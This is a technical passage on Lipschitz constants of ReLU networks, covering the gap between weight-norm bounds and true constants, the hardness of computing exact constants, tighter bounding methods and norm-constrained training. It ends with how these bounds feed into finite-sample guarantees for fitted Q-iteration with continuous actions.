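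Motors have limits in practice, and a bounded action set removes part of the problem. If torques run from −2 to 2, the slope of $a^2$ is at most 4 in absolute value. More generally, if the slope in the action varies continuously with the action, then on a closed, bounded and convex action set it has a maximum at each state, and the function is Lipschitz in the action there. That maximum can still differ from state to state. In the attention example, the slope at $a=0$ grows with $s^2$, and any reasonable torque range includes $a=0$. A single constant for all states also requires bounds on the states, or at least on the features that the network computes from them. A single constant for the whole class further requires that the weights lie in a closed and bounded set and that the slope vary continuously with weights, states and actions together.

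Bounded inputs don't guarantee that a network is Lipschitz if the slope of some component is unbounded on the input set. Examples are layer normalization without the $\varepsilon$ and activation functions such as $\sqrt{|x|}$. Haußmann and colleagues' general assumption on the function class covers networks with any continuous activation, including $\sqrt{|x|}$, provided the weights and inputs are bounded. Their Lipschitz rate requires Lipschitz continuity in the action as a separate condition.

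A plain ReLU network is Lipschitz in the action even when the action set is unbounded, but its constant may be smaller on a bounded set. For example, $\max(0,a)+100\max(0,a-10)$ has constant 101 on the whole real line. If $a$ is a torque between −2 and 2, the second term is always zero and the constant is 1.

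## How far is the weight-norm bound from the true constant?

For the network with two hidden units, the weight-norm bound in the action was 2 and the true constant was 1. The gap can be much larger on deep networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, and found that the product of the layer norms was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope they measured. Critics are much shallower, so their gap is probably far smaller, but it has the same two causes.

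### Why the product is too large

Each weight matrix stretches one input direction most and maps it to some output direction. The weight-norm bound rarely equals the true constant, because that requires each layer's output direction, after the ReLU sets some entries to zero, to be exactly the direction the next matrix stretches most.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculate how much the product of weight norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant when the layers' directions are random. Let the unit vector $u$ be one layer's output direction and the unit vector $v$ the direction that the next matrix stretches most. The ReLU can set any entries to zero, so alignment is greatest when it keeps only the entries where $u_i$ and $v_i$ have the same sign. For random vectors with many entries, the sum of $|u_iv_i|$ is close to $2/\pi$, and about half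 of that comes from entries with matching signs. The best possible alignment is therefore about $1/\pi$, so each ReLU layer multiplies the overestimate by at least $\pi$. Five weight matrices have four ReLU layers between them, so the total factor is about 97. For a critic with two hidden layers it would be about 10. The calculation assumes that each matrix stretches its main direction far more than any other. Trained matrices often don't, so Scaman and Virmaux treat the result as the most one can hope to gain from a better bound.

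The other cause is that some units are never on together. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, give the example

$$Z(x) = \tfrac12-\max(0,x-\tfrac12)-\max(0,\tfrac12-x),\qquad 0\le x\le1.$$

$Z$ is a tent function that rises with slope 1 to a height of ½ and then falls with slope −1. One unit is active to the right of the peak and the other to the left. Each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the weight-norm bound is 2. Composing $Z$ with itself any number of times still gives $Z$, because its output lies between 0 and ½, where $Z$ returns its input unchanged. But the bound doubles with each added copy, so ten copies have a bound of 1,024 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

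Shi and colleagues fix this case with what they call the split spectral norm product. Two units are opposites if the weights and bias of one are the negatives of the other's, so they can't both be positive. For each layer, the method deletes one unit from every pair of opposites, in that layer and the one before it, and takes the largest spectral norm that any choice of deletions gives. The product of these norms is still an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and for $Z$ it equals 1, whatever the number of copies.

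The split bound only helps when units are exact opposites, though. In the earlier network $\max(0,s+a)+\max(0,s-a)$, viewed as a function of the action at a fixed state $s$, the ReLU inputs at $s=0$ are $a$ and $-a$. These are opposites, so the split bound is 1. At $s=-0.1$ the inputs are $a-0.1$ and $-a-0.1$. They are still never positive together, but they are no longer opposites, so the bound goes back to 2.

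### Computing the constant exactly

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which complexity theorists call a two-layer network because it has two weight matrices. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

The difficulty already appears when the output weights are positive and there are no biases. If each row of the first matrix is multiplied by its unit's output weight, the slope in any region is the sum of the scaled rows whose units are on. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding up some of these rows, and with $n$ units there are $2^n$ subsets to try. There is a shortcut if inputs are measured in the 1-norm, because the length of the slope is then its largest entry in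 absolute value. For each input, one adds up the positive and negative entries in its column separately and keeps the total that is larger in absolute value. The largest of these totals across inputs is the Lipschitz constant. No such shortcut is known for the Euclidean norm.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that approximating the constant is also hard. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time in the worst case. If it holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of $d^{1-c}$ for the max norm or the 1-norm, where $d$ is the size of the network's description and $c$ is any positive number. The guaranteed factor must therefore grow almost in proportion to the size of the network. The proof converts the problem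 of finding the largest set of unconnected nodes in a graph, which is among the hardest to approximate, into one of estimating a network's Lipschitz constant.

For networks with three weight matrices, the shape of a typical critic, it is NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, credit this result to Jordan and Dimakis and to a 2025 paper by Froese and others, then ask whether the problem becomes easy when the network has few inputs. The obvious method, listing every linear region, takes roughly $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps for a network with $\ell$ weight matrices, $n$ units in each hidden layer and $d$ inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues prove, again under the exponential time hypothesis, that for a fixed depth the exponent must grow in proportion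 to $d$ for any method, so none is essentially faster.

These results all concern the worst case, so trained networks may still be easier than networks built to be hard. But the results mean that any fast method with a guarantee will sometimes be very far from the true constant.

### One state or all states

If the state is fixed, its terms merge into the biases, and the network's only input is the action. For a single torque and two hidden layers of 256 units, the first layer divides the torque range into at most 257 intervals. Within each interval, every unit of the second layer switches on or off at most once. The network therefore has at most $257^2 = 66{,}049$ linear pieces, and a short program can list them all. The largest absolute slope among the pieces is the exact Lipschitz constant at that state. The list also gives the exact greedy action, because a continuous piecewise linear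 function on a closed interval reaches its maximum at a breakpoint or an endpoint.

This stops working after a few action components. With six, the count is of the order of $256^{12}$, or about $10^{29}$.

The learning theorems need one constant that holds at every state, so the search has to cover states as well as actions. This is hard even when the action is a scalar. Suppose the network has one hidden layer, with the signs of the weights chosen so that every unit adds exactly 1 to the slope in the action when it is on. The slope is then the number of units that are on, and the constant is the largest number of units that some state and action can switch on together. Each unit is on where a linear inequality in the state and action holds, so finding the constant means satisfying as many inequalities as possible from a given list, which is NP-hard when the number of variables can grow.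 For a robot with 17 state variables and six motors, the two-layer critic above has on the order of $256^{46}$ linear pieces, a number with 111 digits.

### Better upper bounds

The weight-norm bound would be the same if every ReLU were replaced with the absolute value function, which also has Lipschitz constant 1. But the absolute value can reverse the sign of a change, and the ReLU never does. If a unit's input changes by $z$, its output changes by some $y$ between 0 and $z$, so

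$$y\,(z-y)\ge0.$$

A method called LipSDP builds a tighter bound from these inequalities, one for each unit. The example with two hidden units is small enough to do by hand. Let two actions at the same state differ by $x$. The units compute $s+a$ and $s-a$, so their inputs change by $x$ and $-x$. Call the changes in their outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. The change in the network's output is $y_1+y_2$, and multiplying out shows that

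$$x^2-(y_1+y_2)^2 = 2y_1(x-y_1)+2y_2(-x-y_2)+(x-y_1+y_2)^2.$$

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the inequality above, and the last is a square, so $|y_1+y_2|\le|x|$. This gives a bound of 1, which is exact.

The state cancelled at the first step, as it did in the weight-norm bound for the action. The same step works for larger networks if we replace the first weight matrix with its action columns $V$. A method of this type therefore gives a bound that holds at every state, and extra state variables add no computation, unlike in the exact problem. However, the bound may not be exact.

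In general, one multiplies each unit's inequality by a nonnegative number and searches for the multipliers that give the smallest bound. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Syed and Hu (2025) explain in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that it takes polynomial time but becomes too slow for very large networks, since the matrix has a row for every hidden unit. ECLipsE-Fast avoids the search by setting each layer's multipliers in turn with a formula that requires one matrix norm. The ordinary weight-norm bound corresponds to another, cruder choice of multipliers in the same matrix condition.

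Syed and Hu found that the ECLipsE-Fast formula is often not the best one. They give each layer a parameter $c$ between 0 and 2, and $c=1$ recovers ECLipsE-Fast. For the example with two hidden units, the bound is $\sqrt{2/c}$, which is about 1.41 for ECLipsE-Fast and approaches the true value of 1 as $c$ approaches 2. In larger networks the best $c$ for one layer depends on all the other layers, so there is no simple rule for choosing it. They propose several other formulas and combine the resulting bounds.

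Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, takes two neighbouring weight matrices at a time and finds the on-off pattern of the units between them that gives the largest norm. For the two-unit example, this again gives 1. Trying every pattern works for layers of up to about 20 units. For larger layers they use a greedy search, which came within 1% of the best pattern wherever they could check. Because the greedy search may miss that pattern, its result is not a guaranteed upper bound.

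Exact methods also exist for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis write the problem as a mixed-integer program, with a 0-1 variable for each unit that indicates whether it is on. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) uses branch and bound. The algorithm starts with the whole input space and computes a rough upper bound on the slope there. It then picks a unit that could be on or off, splits the space along that unit's threshold, and computes an upper bound for each part. It can discard any part whose bound is below a slope already found elsewhere. If stopped early, it still returns valid upper and lower bounds.

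### Lower bounds from sampled gradients

The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest gradient over all the linear regions, so computing gradients at many points inside regions and keeping the longest gives a lower bound. For a critic, this takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient in the action at a chosen state and action.

At a threshold, the computed slope can be one that the function never has. Jordan and Dimakis give an example in PyTorch, which sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0. Random points almost never land on a threshold, but an action of exactly zero might if the critic has no biases and the state is also zero.

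For smooth functions, Luo and colleagues start from a sampled point and look for steeper ones by gradient ascent on the norm of the gradient. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each region, so this method can't find a steeper point there. The remaining options are sampling and jumping between regions.

Sampling gradients can come close to the true constant for a small network. Khromov and Singh trained a small classifier on points in a square, and the longest gradient over the training data was 135.8. A million points spread over the whole square gave 144.2, only 6% more, while the weight-norm bound was 389.1. Splittgerber computed the slope of a small wine-quality network at five million grid points and got 1.677 in under three seconds, against an exact constant of 1.74. For a larger image classifier, ResNet18, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the longest gradients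 and mixed them at random. The gradients at the mixtures were longer than those at ordinary images, but less than twice as long.

These tests support Khromov and Singh's conclusion that the sampled value is close to what they call the effective constant, the largest slope near the data. That is not enough for a greedy policy, which can choose an action from a region with no data. A triangular bump of half-width 0.01 covers 1% of a torque range from −1 to 1, so a hundred random torques all miss it more than a third of the time. With six motors, a bump that narrow in every direction covers a fraction $10^{-12}$ of the action set, so a million random actions will almost certainly miss it.

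### Gaps on trained networks

Splittgerber's exact constants for small trained ReLU networks can be compared directly with the weight-norm bound. The first row of the table is an average over 20 networks trained to compute $|x|$. The other rows are for three networks that predict the age of abalone, the quality of wine and the number of rented bicycles.

| Task | Layer sizes | True constant | Weight-norm bound | Ratio |
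|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | not reported | 1.15 | 3.12 | 2.7 |
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | 11.21 | 14.27 | 1.3 |
| Wine | 11, 12, 12, 1 | 1.74 | 5.86 | 3.4 |
| Bicycles | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | 10,802 | 30,848 | 2.9 |

LipSDP did better, with 1.62 for the absolute value, 11.22 for abalone and 1.84 for wine. But its most accurate version, "network", gave 1.30 for wine and 5,895 for the bicycles, both below the true constants, so it doesn't produce a valid upper bound. The 1.84 comes from a more cautious version, but the figures for abalone and the absolute value come from "network", so they are good estimates without a guarantee.

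Computing the exact constant for the bicycle network took nearly 11 hours. When Splittgerber doubled the width of the wine network's hidden layers to 24 units each, the computation for the ReLU version hadn't finished after 12 hours. A critic with two layers of 256 units is far too large for exact computation.

The ratio grows well beyond 3 as networks get deeper. Scaman and Virmaux's calculation predicts that it multiplies with each layer, which fits the 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50. ResNet50's weight-norm bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training. Training also makes networks steeper. When Khromov and Singh trained a ReLU network with 256 hidden units on a simple one-dimensional version of a handwritten-digit task, the steepest sampled slope grew 63-fold and the weight-norm bound grew 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the slope grew 40-fold and the bound 10-fold. Even at that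 width, the constant at the start is a poor predictor of the constant after training.

I expect a critic with two or three hidden layers to have a ratio between 3 and a few dozen, although none of these experiments measured critics.

### Does training with a norm limit close the gap?

An engineer can also make the bound itself small by limiting the weight norms during training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained feedforward ReLU networks to classify small images, and after every update they reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a limit. The resulting network had a bound of 15.2, while an ordinary network with the same accuracy, 45%, had a bound of 7,618.8. The limited network also lost less accuracy when an attacker altered the images slightly, which suggests that its actual slopes were smaller too.

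Larger models did worse. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text, after changing the attention layers so that a finite bound exists. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21.2% of the next tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. They matched the ordinary model only with a bound of $10^{264}$. The largest activation in that model on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one, so in practice it was far from the worst case.

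When the limit on the weight norms does constrain training, the bound can become fairly tight. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018), Anil, Lucas and Grosse trained handwritten-digit classifiers with a weight-norm bound of 10 and measured how much the networks stretched small changes in the input in different directions. The ReLU networks stretched them by factors between 4 and 8. The paper also proves that the remaining gap isn't an accident of training.

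By their theorem, if every weight matrix in a ReLU network has spectral norm at most 1, and the network's gradient has length exactly 1 at almost every input, then the network is a linear function plus a constant. So no ReLU network with this limit on its weights can equal $|a|$, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

The proof starts from the formula for the gradient in one region,

$$W_{H+1}D_HW_H\cdots D_1W_1,$$

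where $D_k$ again records which units of layer $k$ are on. No factor in the product can lengthen a vector, since all of them have norm at most 1. If the result has length 1, then no factor can have shortened it either. Look at the last hidden layer. The row $W_{H+1}$ has length 1, and so does $W_{H+1}D_H$, which is the same row with the entries of the off units set to zero. Setting a nonzero entry to zero would have made the row shorter. So every unit with a nonzero output weight is on, and this holds at almost every input. For those units the ReLU changes nothing, and one can remove it and merge the last two weight matrices into one. The merged matrix again has norm at most 1, so the same argument applies to the layer below, and so on down to the first. What remains at the end is a single matrix and a bias.

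Anil and colleagues saw the same conflict when they trained networks. As they lowered the allowed Lipschitz constant, the networks kept more of their units on for most inputs, which preserved the slope but made the networks closer to linear.

### The price of a kink

For one hidden layer and a single action, a short calculation shows exactly how much a norm limit costs. Write the network as

$$f(a)=b+\sum_i c_i\max(0,v_ia+b_i).$$

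The slope of $f$ changes only where some unit switches, and the switch of unit $i$ changes it by $|c_iv_i|$. The sizes of these changes therefore add up to at most $\sum_i|c_i||v_i|$, which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is at most the weight-norm bound, the length of $c$ times the length of $v$. So for any choice of weights, the bound is at least the sum of the sizes of the changes in slope.

The slope of $|a|$ changes by 2 at the origin, so the bound is at least 2. The weights in the two-unit example were therefore already the best possible, and training could not have removed the gap. Splittgerber cites a theorem by Huster and others with the same threshold of 2 for ReLU networks whose layers are bounded individually.

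This matters for critics because the most useful shape for a critic is a peak at the best action. Suppose the value falls with slope $L$ on both sides of some torque $b$, as in $-L|a-b|$. Its Lipschitz constant is $L$, but the weight-norm bound is at least $2L$. If a designer limits the bound to $L$ to satisfy a theorem, the sharpest symmetric peak the critic can represent has slope $L/2$. Raising the limit to $2L$ allows the slope-$L$ peak, but the theorem then has to use $2L$.

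The weight-norm bound gets looser as the number of kinks grows. Shi and colleagues use a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1, built by repeating the tent $Z$ at smaller and smaller scales. With 16 teeth it has 31 kinks, so any network with one hidden layer that represents it has a weight-norm bound of at least 62, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. A deep network that repeats the tent five times has a bound of $2^5=32$. Their split norm product for that deep network is 1, because the two units of each tent are exact opposites.

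Changing the activation function avoids the problem. Anil and colleagues replace the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it never shortens a gradient. Two GroupSort units can represent $|a|$ exactly. The first layer maps $a$ to $a/\sqrt2$ and $-a/\sqrt2$, GroupSort sorts the pair, and the output layer subtracts the smaller value from the larger and multiplies the difference by $1/\sqrt2$. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1. Anil and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable choice of norms, GroupSort networks whose weight matrices all have norm 1 can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set. But the weight-norm bound need not be tight after ordinary training. On the absolute value task, Splittgerber's GroupSort networks had an average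 Lipschitz constant of 1.01 and an average bound of 1.62.

### How well can a network approximate with a fixed norm budget?

A zigzag is an unkind target, but a class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant contains zigzags of every fineness. To approximate all of them closely, a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs an ever larger norm budget. Yang and Zhou worked out how much larger, in a result that *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations with norm constrained ReLU neural networks* (2026) quotes. For Lipschitz functions of $d$ inputs, a network with $W$ hidden units and norm budget $K$ has an error of the order of

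$$\max\big\{W^{-1/d},\;K^{-2/(d+1)}\big\}.$$

Once the second term is the larger one, adding units no longer improves this guarantee. Guaranteeing an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a norm budget of about $\varepsilon^{-(d+1)/2}$. With seven inputs in total and an error of 0.1, that is 10,000, ignoring constant factors. An earlier construction by Jiao, Wang and Yang for deeper networks needs about $\varepsilon^{-(d+1)}$, or 100 million in the same case. A learning theorem that uses the norm budget as its Lipschitz constant has to use these numbers, even though the target's own constant may be 1.

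The situation is quite different if one bounds the network's Lipschitz constant directly and leaves the weight norms free. Shi and colleagues cite Gao and others (2024), who showed that deep ReLU networks with uniformly bounded Lipschitz constants can approximate Lipschitz functions. The trees of minima and maxima from the previous section do this too. But checking this bound means computing a Lipschitz constant, which is NP-hard in general.

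Networks with a fixed limit on their norm can be enough to approximate smooth targets. Shi and colleagues measure smoothness with a number $s$, where $s=1$ means Lipschitz and larger values mean roughly that $s$ derivatives exist and are bounded. Their main theorem shows that if $s>d/2+1$, networks with a fixed width, a fixed split norm product and a depth of about $D\log D$ reach an error of the order of $D^{-s/d}$. So a deeper network can approximate the target better without a larger bound on its slope.

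The condition excludes functions that are merely Lipschitz, whatever the dimension, because $d/2+1$ is always greater than 1. It is also demanding for control, since 17 state variables and six motors would require $s$ to exceed 12.5. A rough count for a single input suggests why smoothness helps. The construction starts from a coarse interpolation of the target and corrects it by adding small tents at successively finer scales. At spacing $h$ there are about $1/h$ tents. If the target has smoothness $s$ between 1 and 2, each tent has a height of about $h^s$ and so a slope of about $h^{s-1}$. The Euclidean length of the vector of slopes is then about $h^{s-3/2}$. This shrinks at finer scales if $s$ is greater than 3/2, the theorem's condition for $d=1$, and grows if the target is only Lipschitz.

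Shi and colleagues also turn the approximation result into a method for learning from data. They fit a ReLU network by least squares and add a penalty on its split norm product. With $n$ samples, the expected squared error is of the order of

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, which is the best rate any method can achieve for targets of that smoothness. With $d=4$ and $s=4$, a thousand times more data reduces the squared error about a hundredfold. The expected norm product stays bounded as $n$ grows. That removes, for smooth targets, the problem of networks whose weight-norm bound rises with the sample size. For Lipschitz targets the same formula with $s=1$ gives $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, but the theorem doesn't establish that a network with a fixed norm product can reach it.

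Quadratic functions, which include the Q-functions of linear systems with quadratic costs, are an easy case. The standard way to approximate $x^2$ with a deep ReLU network repeats a sawtooth whose weight-norm bound is $6\sqrt2$, about 8.5, so the bound after $m$ repetitions is $(6\sqrt2)^m$. Shi and colleagues rescale the sawtooth at every step so that its slope stays at 1. Their network of depth $D$ approximates $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 to within $2^{-D}$, and its split norm product never exceeds about 2.3, while the true Lipschitz constant on that interval is 2. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) gets a similar result with a wide network of $k$ units, whose error falls like $1/k^2$ while its norm bound stays at 3.

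A critic can predict values accurately and still have large errors in its slope. A ripple 0.001 high with peaks 0.001 apart barely changes the critic's predictions, but it adds slopes of ±2. An algorithm that improves its policy by following the critic's slope in the action would go wrong. *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations with norm constrained ReLU neural networks* therefore measures the error in the function and its first derivatives together, and proves approximation rates for norm-constrained networks under this stricter measure. These rates also require the target to have at least two derivatives.

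## Why do learning bounds for control assume a Lipschitz class?

Regression makes a critic accurate on average over its data. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick actions whose values the critic overestimates. If there are only a few actions, enough data on each keeps the error small whichever one the policy picks. With continuous torques, almost every torque is missing from the data, and a shared Lipschitz constant is one way to bound the error at the missing ones.

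### Fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration starts from a record of transitions, each with a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$, a reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$, and from an initial guess $Q_0$, usually zero everywhere. In each round it computes the target

$$y_t = r_t+\gamma\max_b Q_k(s_{t+1},b)$$

for every transition and fits the next estimate $Q_{k+1}$ to these targets by regression on $(s_t,a_t)$. The first round therefore learns the immediate reward, the second learns the reward over two steps, and so on.

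The reward and the next state are partly random, so the targets are noisy. Their average for a given state and action is the Bellman target

$$(TQ_k)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b Q_k(s',b)\,\big|\,s,a\big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $s'$ the next state. If the regression recovered this function exactly, the algorithm would be value iteration, an older method for fully known systems. Each round of value iteration shrinks the largest distance from the optimal Q-function by at least a factor of $\gamma$. Real regression leaves a Bellman residual $e_k=Q_{k+1}-TQ_k$, and the quality of the final policy depends on how large this residual is at the actions that policies take.

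Antos and colleagues use least squares and divide each squared error by the density with which the data-collecting policy chose that action. If the policy picks torques near zero four times as often as torques near the limits, a sample near the limits counts four times as much as one near zero. As long as the policy has positive density at every action, the weighted loss equals, on average, the mean squared residual under uniformly random actions, plus a noise term that is the same for every candidate. The regression therefore controls the residual averaged evenly over all actions.

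### Accurate on average, wrong at one action

Suppose a motor has ten possible torques, the data contain each of them equally often, and the root-mean-square residual is 0.01. In the worst case all of the error sits at the one torque that the greedy policy chooses. The residual there is then $\sqrt{10}\times0.01$, about 0.03. With a thousand torques it can be 0.32. The number under the square root is a density ratio: how many times more often the policy takes an action than the data do. The classical bound on the loss of the final policy, as Haußmann and colleagues restate it, is of the order of

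$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_k\|e_k\|,$$

where $\|e_k\|$ is the root-mean-square residual over the data and $C$ is the largest density ratio that any policy can produce.

For a continuous torque the ratio is infinite, because a greedy policy puts probability one on a single torque, and data spread smoothly over the torque range contain that exact torque with probability zero. Haußmann and colleagues prove this for every deterministic policy whenever no single action has positive probability in the data, as when a controller adds Gaussian noise to its greedy action. If the controller played its exact greedy action, for example, half the time, the ratio would be finite for that policy. But the analysis also evaluates the residual at the actions of the optimal policy and of later greedy policies, which are unknown when the data are collected.

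The infinite ratio matters because it allows the narrow bumps described earlier. A bump with the same height but a tenth of the width has a tenth of the average error, but a greedy policy that picks its peak is misled just as badly. The average error alone therefore can't bound the policy's error, so any theorem has to assume something that excludes such bumps.

### What Antos, Munos and Szepesvári assumed in 2007

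The theorem of Antos and colleagues was, as far as they knew, the first finite-sample guarantee for a value-based method with continuous states and actions. It excludes narrow bumps by requiring that every candidate function be "uniformly Lipschitz in its action-argument", with one shared constant $L_A$ in the 1-norm. This controls the estimate $Q_{k+1}$. The residual also contains the target $TQ_k$, so the system needs a similar property:

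$$|r(s,a)-r(s,a')|\le L_r\|a-a'\|_1,\qquad |P(B\,|\,s,a)-P(B\,|\,s,a')|\le L_P\|a-a'\|_1.$$

Here $P(B\,|\,s,a)$ is the probability that the next state lies in the set $B$, and the inequality has to hold for every $B$.

Now compare the residual at two actions. The estimate changes by at most $L_A$ times the distance between them, and the expected reward by at most $L_r$ times that distance. The remaining part of the target is $\gamma$ times an average over next states, and moving the action shifts at most a probability of $L_P\|a-a'\|_1$ from some next states to others. If values lie between 0 and $Q_{\max}$, this changes the average by at most $Q_{\max}L_P\|a-a'\|_1$. The residual is therefore Lipschitz in the action with constant

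$$L=L_A+L_r+\gamma Q_{\max}L_P.$$

With $L_A=5$, $L_r=1$, $L_P=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $Q_{\max}=100$, for example, $L$ is 15.9, and the transitions contribute the largest part. (Antos and colleagues allow values from $-Q_{\max}$ to $Q_{\max}$. The last term then needs a factor of 2, because the shifted probability can move from the worst value to the best. The correction doesn't affect the rate.)

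The condition on transitions can fail even when a small change in action changes the next state only slightly. Suppose that a torque of 1.00 moves an arm to an angle of exactly 0.3 and a torque of 1.01 moves it to 0.3001. If $B$ contains only the angle 0.3, its probability drops from one to zero. The same happens for torques arbitrarily close together, so no finite $L_P$ exists. Noise in the motion can make $L_P$ finite. If the next angle has uniform noise of width 0.05 and its mean moves by 0.01 per unit of torque, $L_P$ is 0.2.

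The theorem has nine numbered assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Closed, bounded sets of states and actions; bounded rewards | Keeps values finite and, with A7, ensures that best actions exist |
| A2 | One long record from a fixed policy, in a steady state, with a quickly fading memory of its past and an action density of at least $\pi_0>0$ | Makes averages over the record reliable |
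| A3 | No state and action make any set of next states more than $C_\nu$ times as likely as in the data | Stops errors from piling up in states that the data miss |
| A4 | A weaker form of A3, averaged over many steps | Gives a guarantee on average over starting states instead of in every state |
| A5 | A uniformly random action makes no set of next states more than $\Gamma_\nu$ times as likely as in the data | Limits the damage from an inexact choice of greedy action |
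| A6 | An action set without thin spikes or cusps | Leaves room for the pyramids described below |
| A7 | Rewards and transitions Lipschitz in the action | Makes the target Lipschitz |
| A8 | One constant $L_A$ for all candidates | Makes the estimate Lipschitz and limits the complexity of the targets |
| A9 | Bounded candidates, and finite pseudo-dimension for the candidates and for a set of policies | Limits overfitting |

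The proof uses either A3 or A4. A2 requires fading memory, which excludes records that repeat themselves. In the extreme case where the state never changes, the learner sees the same observation a thousand times and can't learn about any other state.

### The pyramid lemma

A Lipschitz function can't have a tall peak without also being large around the peak. Fix a state and suppose that the residual has absolute value $h$ at some torque. It can't fall faster than slope $L$, so it stays above a triangle of height $h$ that reaches zero at a distance of $h/L$ on either side. The area of the triangle is $h^2/L$. If the torque range has length 1, the average error $\bar e$ is at least this area, so

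$$h\le\sqrt{L\,\bar e}.$$

An average error of 0.001 therefore allows a peak error of at most 0.1 when $L=10$, but 1.0 when $L=1000$. If the peak is at an end of the range, only half the triangle fits, so the limit rises by a factor of $\sqrt2$, to 0.14 for $L=10$.

With $d$ action components the triangle becomes a pyramid. Its base is the set of actions within 1-norm distance $h/L$ of the peak, which has volume $(2h/L)^d/d!$, and the volume of the pyramid is that number times $h/(d+1)$. Assumption A6 guarantees that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the pyramid stands over the action set if the base is small. Writing $|\mathcal A|$ for the volume of the action set and solving for $h$ gives

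$$h\le\left[\frac{|\mathcal A|\,(d+1)!}{\alpha}\Big(\frac L2\Big)^{d}\,\bar e\right]^{1/(d+1)}.$$

The lemma has a second case, $h\le(d+1)\bar e$, for peaks so broad that the base would be larger than the action set.

Suppose there are six motors, $L=10$, the action set has volume one, and the average error is again 0.001. Well inside the set, $\alpha$ is 1, and the expression in brackets is $5040\times15{,}625\times0.001=78{,}750$. Its seventh root, the limit on the error, is about 5. At a corner of a cube, only 1/64 of the pyramid fits, so the limit is about 9. If the task is a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, a prediction in that range is off by at most 1, so a limit of 5 adds no information.

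To bring the limit down to 0.1, the average error would have to fall to about $1.3\times10^{-15}$. A peak of height 0.1 and slope 10 has a base that extends only 0.01 from its centre. In six dimensions this base takes up less than a ten-trillionth of the action set, so the peak adds very little to an average over all actions.

The limit on the peak error grows as $L^{d/(d+1)}$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $d$ is the number of motors. An estimate of $L$ that is 100 times too large therefore raises the limit by a factor of 10 with one motor and about 52 with six. The class of networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and weights between −1 and 1 has a 1-norm constant of 65,536. With a single torque and an average error of 0.001, this gives a limit of about 8.

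### From one peak to the loss of the policy

The lemma applies in each state separately. The power $1/(d+1)$ is concave, so the inequality survives averaging over states, apart from a second term that is linear in the average error. Write $w$ for the resulting limit on the residual at the actions that matter. Under A3, the loss of the final policy in any state, compared with the optimal policy, is at most

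$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(C_\nu\,w+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^K\Big)$$

after $K$ rounds, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the expected reward. The factor in front is 180 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 19,800 for $\gamma=0.99$. With rewards of at most 1 in absolute value, though, no policy can lose more than 20 or 200 respectively. So even in the most favourable case, $C_\nu=1$, the bound tells us something only if $w$ is below about 0.11 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.01 for $\gamma=0.99$. The peak of 0.1 from the example with one motor barely passes the first test and fails the second.

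As a numerical guarantee, then, the theorem is weak. Its main value is that it shows what makes the loss go to zero. In simplified form, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

$$C\left\{\left[E_1+e^*+\frac{(\log N+\log(K/\delta))^{(\kappa+1)/(4\kappa)}}{N^{1/4}}\right]^{1/(d+1)}+\gamma^K\right\},$$

where $N$ is the length of the record and $\kappa$ measures how fast the system forgets its past. $E_1$ is the approximation error of the function class: the largest error that remains when the best candidate tries to match a target. $e^*$ is the corresponding error for a set of policies, which the algorithm uses to find good actions. The constant $C$ contains $L_A$, $L_r$, $L_P$ and the other quantities from the assumptions.

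If both approximation errors are zero, the loss shrinks like $N^{-1/(4(d+1))}$ up to logarithms: $N^{-1/8}$ with one motor and $N^{-1/28}$ with six. The 4 arises because $N$ samples determine the average squared loss of all candidates at once only to within about $N^{-1/2}$, and the residual is the square root of a squared loss. The $d+1$ is the power from the pyramid lemma. (Haußmann and colleagues have since improved the exponent by averaging over a small window of actions in the analysis.)

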